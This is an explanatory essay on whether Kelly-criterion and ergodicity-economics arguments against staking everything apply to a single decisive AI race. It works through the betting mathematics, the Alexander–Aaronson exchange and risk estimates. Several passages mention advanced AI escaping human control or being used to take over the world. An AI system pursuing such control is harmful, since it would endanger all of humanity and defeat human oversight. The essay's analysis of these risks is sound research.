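# Whether growth-optimal betting arguments apply to a single decisive AI race

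## The AI race as a bet, and the argument against staking everything

A decisive AI race is a contest to develop advanced artificial intelligence whose winner gains lasting dominance over the losers. Some writers describe such a race as a gamble because a state or company might stake nearly everything it has on one uncertain outcome. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs published what is now the best-known rule for how much to stake. It is for gamblers and investors who bet repeatedly and reinvest their winnings, and it advises them to hold something back from any bet that could wipe out the stake, however good the odds. Writers disagree about whether that advice applies to a race that may happen only once.

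### What would make a race decisive

People use "AI race" for anything from rival product launches to a contest between superpowers. A firm that releases a chatbot six months late loses customers but can try again with its next model, whereas the losers of a decisive race would not get another chance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the prize as a "decisive strategic advantage", enough military superiority to effectively take over the world. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the winner could then use that advantage to stop every other AI programme by force, making its dominance permanent. Both papers are about artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

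Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that at most one party can win such a contest. They also show how widely the idea has spread in American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a two-sided race may not have begun.

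It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat this as an assumption behind the case for racing, and quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects those with superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". They note that such dominance would require the technology to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might gain no such advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a capable rival could also catch up by stealing models, which states can do at current levels of cybersecurity.

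In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat decisiveness as a matter of degree. Their game-theoretic model includes a "winner's advantage" that ranges from 0, where coming first brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all. A decisive race lies at or near 1.

### What each party puts at risk

A company's stake is mostly money, and it stakes everything when it commits so much that one wrong forecast would end the firm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described this risk on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and at that rate would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company had to choose its computing capacity before it knew its revenue. Amodei said that if it bought $1 trillion of computing a year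 and revenue came to $800 billion, no hedge on earth could save it from bankruptcy. He chose to buy less and risk being unable to meet demand. When the interviewer objected that the larger purchase would pay off if a competitor was making it, Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

A company can bet a very large sum without staking everything it has. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's remarks alongside the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet (up to $185 billion) and Meta (up to $135 billion). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer in 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be unfortunate but that building too slowly was the higher risk (Fortune, 2025). He also said that Meta was not at risk of going out of business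 (Republic World, 2025), so by his own account he was making an enormous bet with only part of the company's bankroll.

In a decisive race, a state might spend a small share of national income on AI and still have its independence at risk, because what it would lose to a dominant rival does not depend on what it spent. It could lose just as much by staying out. A roulette player, by contrast, can lose only the money he bets, and loses nothing if he doesn't play. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing itself could also provoke a war between nuclear powers, and that the racers could lose control of the AI they build.

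The risk of losing control of AI extends the stakes of the race to all of humanity. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can win safely, lose safely, or be ruined along with everyone else in a catastrophe. They call the catastrophe a public cost because it falls on both the developer and its rival, and in their model it can exceed the entire benefit of a safe win. The model assigns racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. A party that races is therefore betting with other people's lives as well as its own, and no rule for managing a private bankroll was designed for that.

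### Expected value, utility and attitudes to risk

Suppose a woman with $100,000 can bet on one toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 2.5, to $250,000, and tails divides it by 2.5, to $40,000. The *expected value* of the bet is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which here is $145,000. This is more than the $100,000 she has, so a person who cared only about expected value would accept.

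She may reasonably hesitate, because money has *diminishing returns*. An extra $60,000 does less for someone with $190,000 than for someone with $40,000. Economists handle this by giving each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is rather than how much money it contains. *Expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. With *log utility*, each doubling of wealth is worth the same. In an example from *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 adds as much well-being as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If she had log utility, she would be indifferent to the coin toss, because multiplying her wealth by 2.5 would gain as much utility as dividing it by 2.5 would lose.

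Log utility is one member of a family. If *w* is wealth, the family has the form

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with u(w) = log w when γ = 1.

The number γ is *relative risk aversion*, and it measures how strongly utility bends. The same coin toss is worth different sure amounts to people with different values of γ:

| Relative risk aversion | Sure wealth as good as the bet | Choice, starting from $100,000 |
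| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0 (risk-neutral) | $145,000 | accept |
| γ = 1 (log utility) | $100,000 | indifferent |
| γ = 2 | about $69,000 | refuse |

Kelly's rule corresponds to log utility, or a risk aversion of γ = 1, as *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) explains. Someone with log utility accepts more risk than most people do, according to *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), a study of how people bet on a biased coin.

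Now suppose tails leaves her with nothing. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so under log utility no prize is large enough to justify any chance of total loss. The same is true for every γ above 1. When γ is below 1, having nothing has a finite utility, so a large enough prize can justify staking everything. An absolute ban on risking total loss therefore follows from only some attitudes to risk.

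A finite loss can still justify great caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the economic gains of transformative AI. If the danger comes all at once, when AI takes over, the planner accepts it only if its probability is below 0.28%. That limit is above zero, so the calculation does not treat the loss as infinite, but it is far below the 15% in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Anyone who accepts both numbers already has a case against racing that does not depend on betting theory.

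### The argument in premises

The argument from betting theory takes another route:

1. Wise bettors who bet repeatedly never stake everything on one bet, even at good odds.
2. A party that races all-out for AI dominance stakes everything.
3. The race is relevantly like one of those bettors' bets.
4. So no party should race all-out.

Both practice and arithmetic support Premise 1. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long sequences of bets, recounts how the mathematician Edward Thorp used Kelly's reasoning to size his bets at blackjack and later his positions in securities. The professional gambler Bill Benter was more cautious and staked only a fraction of what the rule recommends, because his estimates of the odds might be wrong. The coin study shows why such bettors avoid staking everything. Players began with $25 and bet at even money on a coin that came up heads 60% of the time.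 Kelly's rule says to stake 20% of the account on each flip. If players instead staked everything on each of ten flips, with no cap on winnings, they would average about $155 each, but 99.4% of them would end with nothing. The whole average would come from the few who won every flip.

Bloggers applied the rule outside finance well before anyone applied it to an AI race. *Kelly bet on everything* (2020) opens with the idea that finance is about making bets "but so is everything else". The rule was extended to technology as a whole in 2023.

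### Alexander's reply to Aaronson

The best-known version of the argument is Scott Alexander's blog post "Kelly Bets On Civilization" (March 2023). It responds to *Should GPT exist?*, a post published that February by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson's main example was nuclear power. He argued that activists of the 1970s and 1980s, certain that they were saving the world, drove up the cost of nuclear power, which forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and helped bring about the climate crisis. He concluded that people should distrust confident predictions about a frightening technology, and that "we should hold our fire" on AI until we know more. He also wrote that, to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02, which he called his "Faust parameter".

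Alexander agreed about nuclear power and added other cases in which caution had done great harm, including housing regulation. He thought technology in general was a great bet, because some inventions turn out badly but the losses are limited and the gains from the others more than cover them. He objected to the size of the stake: "you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great". In his view, pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting 100%.

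Alexander illustrated the difference with two imaginary histories. In one, people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. Some people die in accidents, and everyone else ends up safe and rich. In the other, people try ten technologies like AI with the same odds. They have a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies. Alexander concluded that a risk to everything calls for different treatment from other risks, but not that nobody should ever build AI.

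The argument depends heavily on the odds. At a 2% risk each, ten such ventures would leave humanity an 82% chance of survival. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, an estimate he kept separate from his Faust parameter. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". The two men disagreed about probabilities at least as much as about betting.

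Readers of Alexander's post raised other objections. Several disputed the Kelly rule itself, arguing that its stakes maximize expected utility only for someone with log utility, and that a person who valued every dollar equally should bet everything each time. One reader doubted that AI research is a single all-or-nothing bet, since it consists of many projects and people can try a little, look at the result, and then decide whether to do more. Another argued that refusing to build AI at all is the real 100% bet, because it makes sense only for someone certain of disaster. A gambler can also leave the casino, whereas a developer who abstains may see somebody else build the same thing.

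### A different argument with the same conclusion

A second argument against all-out racing also uses log utility and is easy to confuse with Alexander's. Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, made it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He imagines that AI multiplies the world's total resources a thousandfold. Two rivals who now hold half each could then split the result and both be far richer. The extra gain from seizing 90% looks small by comparison, and trying to seize it risks a war.

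Suppose one rival can either take a guaranteed half of the enlarged total or gamble on getting all of it, and that losing would leave it with its present resources. A risk-neutral rival would gamble if its chance of winning exceeded about 50%. The guaranteed half multiplies present resources by 1,000, which is about ten doublings, and winning everything adds only one more. A rival with log utility should therefore refuse the gamble unless its chance of winning exceeds 91%.

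This calculation depends on the guaranteed share, not on repeated bets. Drexler notes that his argument concerns what is in effect a single decision, and that a series of small decisions would be different. If the winner of a decisive race can take everything, and no rival can credibly promise to divide the gains, the safe option does not exist. Drexler also acknowledges that some people want power over others for its own sake, and growth in total resources does little to satisfy them. Alexander's argument has neither weakness, because it depends on the possibility of ruin whether or not anyone has offered a share.

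### Where the argument is weakest

The betting argument therefore rests mainly on premise 3, the likeness between the race and a repeated bettor's bet. Premise 1 is sound advice for the people it describes. Whether premise 2 is true depends on the party, and Amodei and Zuckerberg both describe companies that are holding something back. But the advice to gamblers applies to the race only if the reason for it does too, and the usual reason is that a ruined player misses all the good bets still to come. Alexander's own illustration relies on repetition. He gets to 1,023 deaths in 1,024 by running the AI gamble ten times, while a single run at the same odds leaves a one-in-two chance of survival. That risk is appalling because of what people would lose, not because of compounding. In a decisive race, winning also ends the series, just as losing does, because the winner has no equal left to race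 against.

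## The Kelly rule and the conditions it needs

Kelly's advice to hold some money back comes from a calculation about growth. It assumes that a gambler makes the same favourable bet repeatedly and reinvests the winnings, so each result multiplies the money available for the next bet. This is *multiplicative repetition*. Under *additive repetition*, the gambler bets a fixed sum each time and adds up the gains and losses. Kelly recommended a limited stake under multiplicative repetition and the largest possible stake under additive repetition.

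### Deriving the stake

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) is about communication channels and uses a gambler as an illustration. The gambler has a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the old odds. If the wire were always right, he would stake all his money on every game and double it each time. If the wire is noisy, some of the messages are wrong, and he has to decide how much to risk on each one.

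Suppose he wins with probability *p* and loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. A winning bet pays a profit of *b* for every 1 staked, and a losing bet costs the whole stake. If he always stakes the same fraction *f* of his money, each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + *bf* and each loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The order of wins and losses makes no difference. After *N* bets, of which he has won *W* and lost *L*, his starting wealth V₀ has become

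V_N = V₀ × (1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and dividing by *N* gives the average growth per bet:

(1/N) log(V_N / V₀) = (W/N) log(1 + bf) + (L/N) log(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, the share of bets he wins settles down to *p* as the series gets longer, and the share he loses settles down to *q*. His long-run growth rate is therefore

G = p log(1 + bf) + q log(1 − f).

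G is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f). Solving for the stake gives

f = p − q/b.

This is the Kelly rule for a win-or-lose bet. Economists call the resulting strategy *growth-optimal* because no other fixed fraction gives a higher long-run compound growth rate. If the formula gives zero or less, the bet is not favourable and the gambler should not take it.

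G falls without limit as *f* approaches 1, because a gambler who stakes everything is left with nothing after one loss. The rule therefore recommends a stake of 100% only when losing is impossible. But if the odds were good enough, a party following the rule could still risk nearly all it had. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling in two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, and Pabrai invested 10%.

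### The coin that lands heads 60% of the time

For an even-money bet, *b* is 1 and the rule reduces to *p* − *q*. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the stake is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of current wealth. A gambler with $25 bets $5, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. The growth rate is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2.03% a round. Other stakes do worse:

| Fraction staked on each flip | Change in expected wealth per flip | Long-run growth per flip |
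| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +2% | +1.52% |
| 20% (Kelly) | +4% | +2.03% |
| 30% | +6% | +1.49% |
| 39% | +7.8% | about 0 |
| 60% | +12% | −8.1% |
| 100% | +20% | total loss |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but growth peaks at a stake of 20% and turns negative at about 39%, because an equal percentage gain doesn't make up for a loss. A gambler who loses 60% of his money and then wins 60% on what remains has 64% of what he started with.

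Someone who stakes everything on each flip has the highest expected wealth. After ten flips it is 1.2^10, or 6.19 times the starting amount, compared with 1.48 times for the Kelly bettor. As in the earlier ten-flip example, that average comes entirely from the 0.6% of players who win every flip. The Kelly bettor's typical result, with six heads and four tails, is a gain of 22%.

If the game is long enough, the average outcome is misleading for a Kelly bettor too. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calculates that $25 bet at the Kelly stake for 300 flips, with no cap on winnings, would grow to an expected value of $3,220,637 but a median of $10,504. In the actual experiment, which capped winnings, 18 of the 61 players bet their entire account on a single flip at some point, and 28% finished with less than $2. Only five said they had heard of Kelly's rule.

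### How the number of rounds changes the comparison

If a Kelly bettor and an all-in bettor start with equal wealth and bet on the same flips, the all-in bettor is ahead after *n* rounds only if every flip came up heads. The Kelly bettor is therefore ahead with probability 1 − 0.6^n.

| Rounds | Chance that the Kelly bettor is ahead | Expected wealth, all-in | Expected wealth, Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
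| 1 | 40% | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 2.49 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 6.19 | 1.48 |

In a single round, the all-in bettor usually comes out ahead of the Kelly bettor. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, notes that any stake larger than Kelly's leads after one flip with probability *p*, the probability of winning the flip.

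The 64% figure for two rounds also makes the Kelly bettor's results look better than they are. He leads whenever at least one flip comes up tails, but he loses money in all of those cases. He ends with 96% of his starting wealth after one head and one tail, and 64% after two tails, so a person who refused to play would be ahead of both bettors. Over so few rounds, the Kelly bettor leads the all-in bettor only by avoiding ruin, because growth has not yet had time to matter.

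A Kelly bettor can take a very long time to pull ahead of a rival who bets slightly too little or too much. Thorp compares the Kelly stake of 2% with a stake of 1% on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead after 10,000 flips, and about a 98% chance after 160,000. Thorp concludes that the length of "the long run" can vary without limit and that each application needs its own analysis.

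Some defenders of the rule appeal to the median, the outcome a gambler has an even chance of matching or beating. Ethier (2004) shows that Kelly betting maximizes the median of the gambler's fortune and argues that this is a good reason to use it. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, gives an exact method for a limited number of rounds. With the 60% coin and three rounds, the stake that maximizes the median is one third of wealth. Applying Long's formula to other lengths gives 100% for one round, 0% for two, and the Kelly stake of 20% for five or ten. The median-maximizing stake converges to Kelly's as the number of rounds grows, but for a single round it is the gambler's entire wealth, the opposite of what the betting argument against an all-out race needs.

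### Breiman's theorems

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also stake a fixed fraction. He said that theorems remained to be proved about strategies that change from bet to bet. The statistician Breiman proved them in 1961 in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. He assumed that the gambler plays independent repetitions of one favourable game, can divide money as finely as he likes, and has an infinitely wealthy friend who will match any bet.

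Breiman's first theorem concerns the average number of rounds a strategy needs to reach a target fortune. As the target grows towards infinity, the Kelly bettor's average time becomes at least as short as any rival's. For finite targets, Breiman proves a weaker guarantee that the Kelly bettor's average time exceeds a rival's by at most a fixed number of rounds, whatever the target or the rival's strategy. On the 60% coin that number is about nine, because the Kelly bettor can overshoot the target by at most one 20% win, which is worth about nine rounds of average growth. The finite guarantee is therefore useless to a gambler who is allowed fewer than nine rounds.

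Two further theorems compare the Kelly bettor's wealth with a rival's as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's settles at a finite value whose expected value is no more than 1. If the rival's strategy does not come close to Kelly's in the long run, that ratio falls toward zero.

One step of the proof shows that the average ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is never above 1 after any number of rounds, including one. In a single flip of the 60% coin, the all-in bettor ends with 2/1.2 times the Kelly bettor's wealth with probability 0.6 and with nothing otherwise, so the average ratio is exactly 1. The all-in bettor still finishes ahead 60% of the time, because the guarantee limits the average size of the ratio and not the chance that a rival leads.

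Breiman's last theorem concerns a gambler who has a limited number of coin tosses and wants the best chance of reaching a particular sum. As the number of tosses grows, the Kelly bettor's chance approaches the best possible one for every target. In short games the gap can be wide. A gambler who must double his money in one toss of the 60% coin has a 60% chance if he stakes everything and none if he makes the Kelly stake of 20%. The gap is small in Thorp's example, where a gambler must multiply his money by 1,024 in ten tosses. He can succeed only by staking everything every time, which works with probability *p*^10, or 0.6% for the 60% coin, so a Kelly bettor, who has no chance, gives up very little. Breiman described the Kelly strategy as asymptotically best by all reasonable standards, and as "suboptimal" but a good approximation when the game is finite.

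Breiman's requirement that the bets be independent is unnecessary. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved that an investor who maximizes expected log return at each stage, given what he knows by then, does best in the long run with no restriction on how the market behaves. The odds may change and past results may influence later ones, but the result still applies only over a long sequence of bets.

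One result favours the Kelly stake in a single bet between two rivals who care only about finishing ahead. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover proved it in 1980, and Ferguson explains it in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*. Two players start with a dollar each. Before betting, each may exchange the dollar for any random sum that is never negative and averages one dollar. Both then bet on the same flip, and the richer player wins. The best strategy is to exchange the dollar for a sum drawn uniformly between $0 and $2, then stake the Kelly fraction of that sum. Against an opponent who keeps the dollar and bets it all on the 60% coin, this strategy lowers the opponent's chance of winning from 60% to 50%.

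The result depends on the preliminary gamble, since without it the all-in player would still win 60% of the time. Ferguson also shows that the result fails when the players bet on separate coins. If each coin lands heads 75% of the time, the opponent who stakes everything wins with probability 9/16. Only an unusual contest would meet these conditions.

### What Kelly said about his own rule

Kelly anticipated the objection that a gambler should stake everything to maximize his expected winnings. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the answer depends on the "relative values (to the gambler) of being broke or possessing a fortune". He replied by comparing two gamblers in a game that never ends. The one who bets Kelly's fraction will, with probability one, "get ahead and stay ahead" of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction. Kelly then assumed for the rest of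 the paper that the gambler wants to maximize growth.

The best stake in a single bet depends on the gambler's utility function. Suppose the 60% coin will be tossed only once, and the gambler has constant relative risk aversion γ. With log utility (γ = 1) he should stake 20% of his bankroll, as Kelly's rule recommends. With γ = 2 he should stake about 10%, with γ = 0.5 about 38%, and a risk-neutral gambler should stake everything. Ferguson calls the log-utility case a "small sample justification" of Kelly betting, because it needs no long run. *A resource theory of gambling* uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that the optimal strategies in a one-shot bet maximize expected utility and vary with the gambler's risk aversion.

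Recommending the Kelly stake for a one-off bet on these grounds therefore adds a premise about what the bettor values. Kelly did not want that premise, and wrote that his gambler's reason for maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth "has nothing to do with the value function" he attaches to money. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, but it does not apply to a single bet.

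Repeated betting justifies the Kelly rule only if wins and losses carry over into later stakes. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but does not let him reinvest his winnings. Under this additive repetition, Kelly said, the gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever outcome has the highest expected return. On the 60% coin, he would gain an average of 20 cents a week, or about $20 over 100 weeks, while a man who bet 20 cents of his dollar each week would gain about $4. A loss costs him that week's dollar but does not reduce the next week's. Kelly noted that this gambler would, with probability one, get ahead of anyone who divided the money differently. Kelly had used the same long-run standard to defend the cautious stake, but here it supports betting the full dollar every week.

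At the end of the paper, Kelly named two "essential requirements" for applying the theory outside gambling. The investor must be able to reinvest profits and to control or vary the amount that goes into each bet. The second requirement is easy to overlook in a casino, where a player can bet any number of chips. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) describes the standard model, in which the bettor also sets aside the unstaked fraction of his wealth and still has all of it after a loss. If he could lose some of that money too, the factor 1 − *f* in the derivation would be wrong, and so would the stake calculated from it.

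### Fractional Kelly

Many people who accept the rule bet less than it recommends. *Fractional Kelly* means staking a fixed part of the Kelly stake, such as half, and keeping the rest in cash. On the 60% coin, half Kelly is a 10% stake, which reduces growth by about a quarter. Thorp calculates that, for small frequent bets, a full Kelly bettor has a one-in-two chance of losing half his starting capital at some point, and a half Kelly bettor has a one-in-eight chance. He reports that most blackjack players and teams he knew of strongly preferred the safer version.

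A simulation by Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, shows that betting the full Kelly stake can lose most of a gambler's money even over a long series of favorable bets. Each simulated gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Out of 1,000 runs with the full Kelly stake, 166 ended with more than $100,000, but 130 ended with no more than the original $1,000, and the worst ended with $18. With half the Kelly stake, only one run ended with more than $100,000, but only 46 failed to make money, and the worst ended with $145.

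Estimation error is a second reason to stake less. Suppose a gambler believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time when the true figure is 55%. He stakes 20%, twice the correct amount, and his long-run growth falls to about zero, although every bet he makes is favourable. A half Kelly bettor with the same belief would stake the correct 10% and grow by about 0.5% a round. Overbetting also does more harm than underbetting by the same amount, because it both lowers growth and increases the risk of large losses. Thorp therefore advises investors to assume that their true edge is smaller than they estimate. A gambler can check his estimate of a coin by tossing it many times, but few bets outside a casino can be tested this way.

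### The conditions

The growth argument for limiting a stake applies in full to a bet when:

1. **The series is long.** Many more favourable bets follow this one, and the bettor can take them if he is still solvent. They need not be identical or independent.
2. **Results multiply.** Winnings and losses carry over into the amount available for the next bet.
3. **The stake is adjustable.** The bettor can choose any fraction of his wealth, including a small one or none.
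4. **Unstaked wealth is safe.** After a loss, he still has everything he held back.
5. **The stake does not change the odds.** The derivation varies *f* while *p* and *b* stay fixed, and Breiman's wealthy friend matches any bet on the same terms.
6. **The odds are known, at least roughly.** If they are uncertain, the bettor needs a margin for error, which is one purpose of fractional Kelly.
7. **The bettor wants long-run growth.** Someone who has to reach a fixed sum by a deadline, or to beat a rival in a single round, may do better with a larger stake.

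## The ergodicity argument and what its authors say about one-shot bets

Kelly justified his rule by its long-run results, and economists can justify it for people with log utility. The physicist Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, argues that everyone has a reason to maximize growth, whatever their taste for risk, because each person lives through a single history and cannot collect the average of all the histories that might have happened. He and his colleagues call this approach *ergodicity economics*. If it applied to a decisive AI race, one could argue against staking everything without assuming anything about what a state or company values.

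### Peters's coin

The usual example, which Peters and Adamou (2026) repeat in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, is a player who repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Each head multiplies his wealth by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.6. If he starts with $100, he has either $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105. The average wealth of a very large group of players, each tossing a separate coin, is called the *ensemble average*, and it therefore grows by 5% a round.

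A single player who keeps tossing gets about as many tails as heads. One of each multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so he loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. This long-run rate is the *time average*. A quantity is *ergodic* when its ensemble average and time average are equal. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, because its ensemble average rises while its time average falls.

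The difference appears only with repeated play. *The Peters Paradox* points out that someone who plays once is equally likely to have $150 or $60, while someone who plays twice is most likely to have $90.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $105 | (even chance of $60 or $150) | 50% |
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
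| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

In *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) reports simulating 10,000 players for 100 rounds. 86% lost money, and the median player finished with 52 cents. The mean final amount was $22,303, and one player held 53% of all the money.

The coin is a good bet at a smaller stake. If a player exposes only a quarter of his wealth to each toss, the Kelly stake, his wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. He loses in the original game because he has to expose all of it, but he never goes broke, since each tail leaves him 60% of what he had. Peters's coin is therefore a milder gamble than a race in which the loser keeps nothing.

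### Why the rule depends on how the bet repeats

As in Kelly's derivation, logarithms turn the product of many tosses into a sum, so the average change in log wealth per round approaches its expected value. For this coin, that value is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6 ≈ −0.053. The change in log wealth is ergodic because its average across many players in one round equals its average over many rounds for one player. A player who maximizes the expected change in log wealth therefore also maximizes his own long-run growth.

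If each head instead adds $50 and each tail takes away $40, however much the player has, the average change in wealth approaches ½ × $50 − ½ × $40 = $5 a round. Under this additive repetition, the change in wealth itself is ergodic, and a player who wants growth should accept. When Collins simulated this version, 87% of players were ahead after 100 rounds and the median player had $600. But 5,433 of the 10,000 players had fallen below zero at some point, and many of them would have had to stop if they couldn't borrow.

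In both games, the first toss leaves a player who starts with $100 with either $150 or $60. Under Peters's approach, he should refuse that toss if later tosses multiply his wealth and accept it if they add or subtract fixed amounts. Peters and Gell-Mann (2016), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, therefore treat a gamble as underspecified until someone states how it repeats. They think multiplication is usually more realistic, because a millionaire's fortune rises and falls by larger amounts than a poor person's savings.

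Peters and Adamou extend the method to other patterns of repetition. For each suitable pattern, they look for an "ergodicity transformation", a function of wealth whose average change is the same across players and over time. An expected-utility maximizer grows fastest if her utility function is this function. It is linear for additive repetition (γ = 0), logarithmic for multiplicative repetition (γ = 1), and a square root for a pattern in between (γ = 0.5). When large fortunes fluctuate less than small ones, the function curves upward and the growth-optimal player seeks risk. Poor players then have good reason to gamble, because anyone who becomes rich is likely to stay rich.

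A decisive AI race offers that kind of prize, since the winner's dominance would last. Peters and Adamou's example doesn't include a final defeat, so it doesn't make racing growth-optimal. But it shows that nobody can derive a general rule of caution from ergodicity economics without first specifying how wealth changes after the bet.

### What Peters and Gell-Mann say about single bets

Economists often analyse a gamble as a one-shot game, with nothing before or after it. Peters and Gell-Mann call this set-up "ill-conceived" because any gamble affects what the gambler can do next. "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again," they write. In their view, a bet that looks single is nearly always part of a longer history, and that history is the reason for caution.

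They then describe a truly one-shot bet, in which a player who does not believe in an afterlife bets on a coin toss and will "drop dead" once it is over. They write, "Our methods are not developed for such a-typical cases," and accept that those methods give little insight into the situations a one-shot game might represent.

The man who loses his house faces a worse future, but the dying man has no future over which to average outcomes. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore have no advice for the dying man, cautious or bold. Anyone who cites their work against all-out racing has to show that a party in the race is more like the man betting his house than the dying man.

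### A race that ends everything

If the loser of a decisive race is destroyed or permanently subdued, its position is close to the dying man's. It will never place another bet, so what it has left can't affect later stakes. But the dying man dies whichever way the coin lands, while the winner of a race goes on to use what it has won. If the race ends in a catastrophe that kills everyone, neither side has a later bet to protect.

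Someone could still try to apply the method by treating defeat as multiplication by zero. Any chance of defeat then makes the expected growth rate minus infinity. This is weaker support for Alexander's rule against betting everything than it seems, because the growth rate describes a party that runs the same race over and over and so is certain to lose eventually. A party that races once may have only a 1% chance of defeat. The expected growth rate is also minus infinity whether the chance of defeat is 1% or 99%, so it can't be used to distinguish a fairly safe race from a nearly hopeless one.

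### A race that leaves survivors

Like the man who has lost his house, a state that loses the race but keeps its territory, its industry and some ability to compete enters every later contest with fewer resources. Peters and Gell-Mann's criticism of one-shot thinking applies directly to such a state. If comparable contests keep coming, staking nearly everything on each one is overbetting in the ordinary Kelly sense.

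The argument is weaker if the survivors never face another bet of similar size. Suppose a state tosses Peters's coin once and then grows by 3% a year, whatever the result. It will always be either 50% richer or 40% poorer than if it had abstained. Yet its long-run growth rate is 3% in both cases, because the effect of a single toss on the average shrinks towards zero over time. Peters and Adamou define the growth-optimal choice as the one whose probability of being ahead approaches 1 as the wait gets longer. Here the bettor's probability of being ahead of the abstainer stays at one half however long they wait, so neither choice meets the definition.

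The ergodicity argument also gives no answer if the race permanently fixes each party's growth rate. Suppose the winner then grows by 5% a year and the loser by 1%. Each has a well-defined time average, but no party's history contains both rates. Peters and Adamou exclude such cases by requiring the growth rate to be ergodic, so that every history leads to the same long-run rate. To decide whether to enter this race, a state would have to weight 5% and 1% by their probabilities, which is an average over possible worlds of the kind Peters wanted to avoid.

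Recent extensions of the theory still rely on long histories. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) covers games between rivals who each maximize the time-average growth of their capital. When a transformation can turn the growth process into an additive one, the equilibria of such a game match the Nash equilibria (where no player can gain by changing strategy alone) of an ordinary game. Two growth-maximizing racers would then behave like ordinary players with particular utility functions, but the reason for choosing those functions would still be that capital keeps growing over time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a way to train AI agents on a mixture of expected reward and long-run growth. The method estimates growth from a sliding window of results along a single agent's history, whereas a race that happens once supplies only one result.

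### Shared and separate risks

Part of Peters's argument does not depend on the bet being repeated. Nobody can collect an ensemble average unless many parties take separate risks and pool the results, as members of an insurance scheme do. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that expected value may be relevant to a member of a large group that shares resources.

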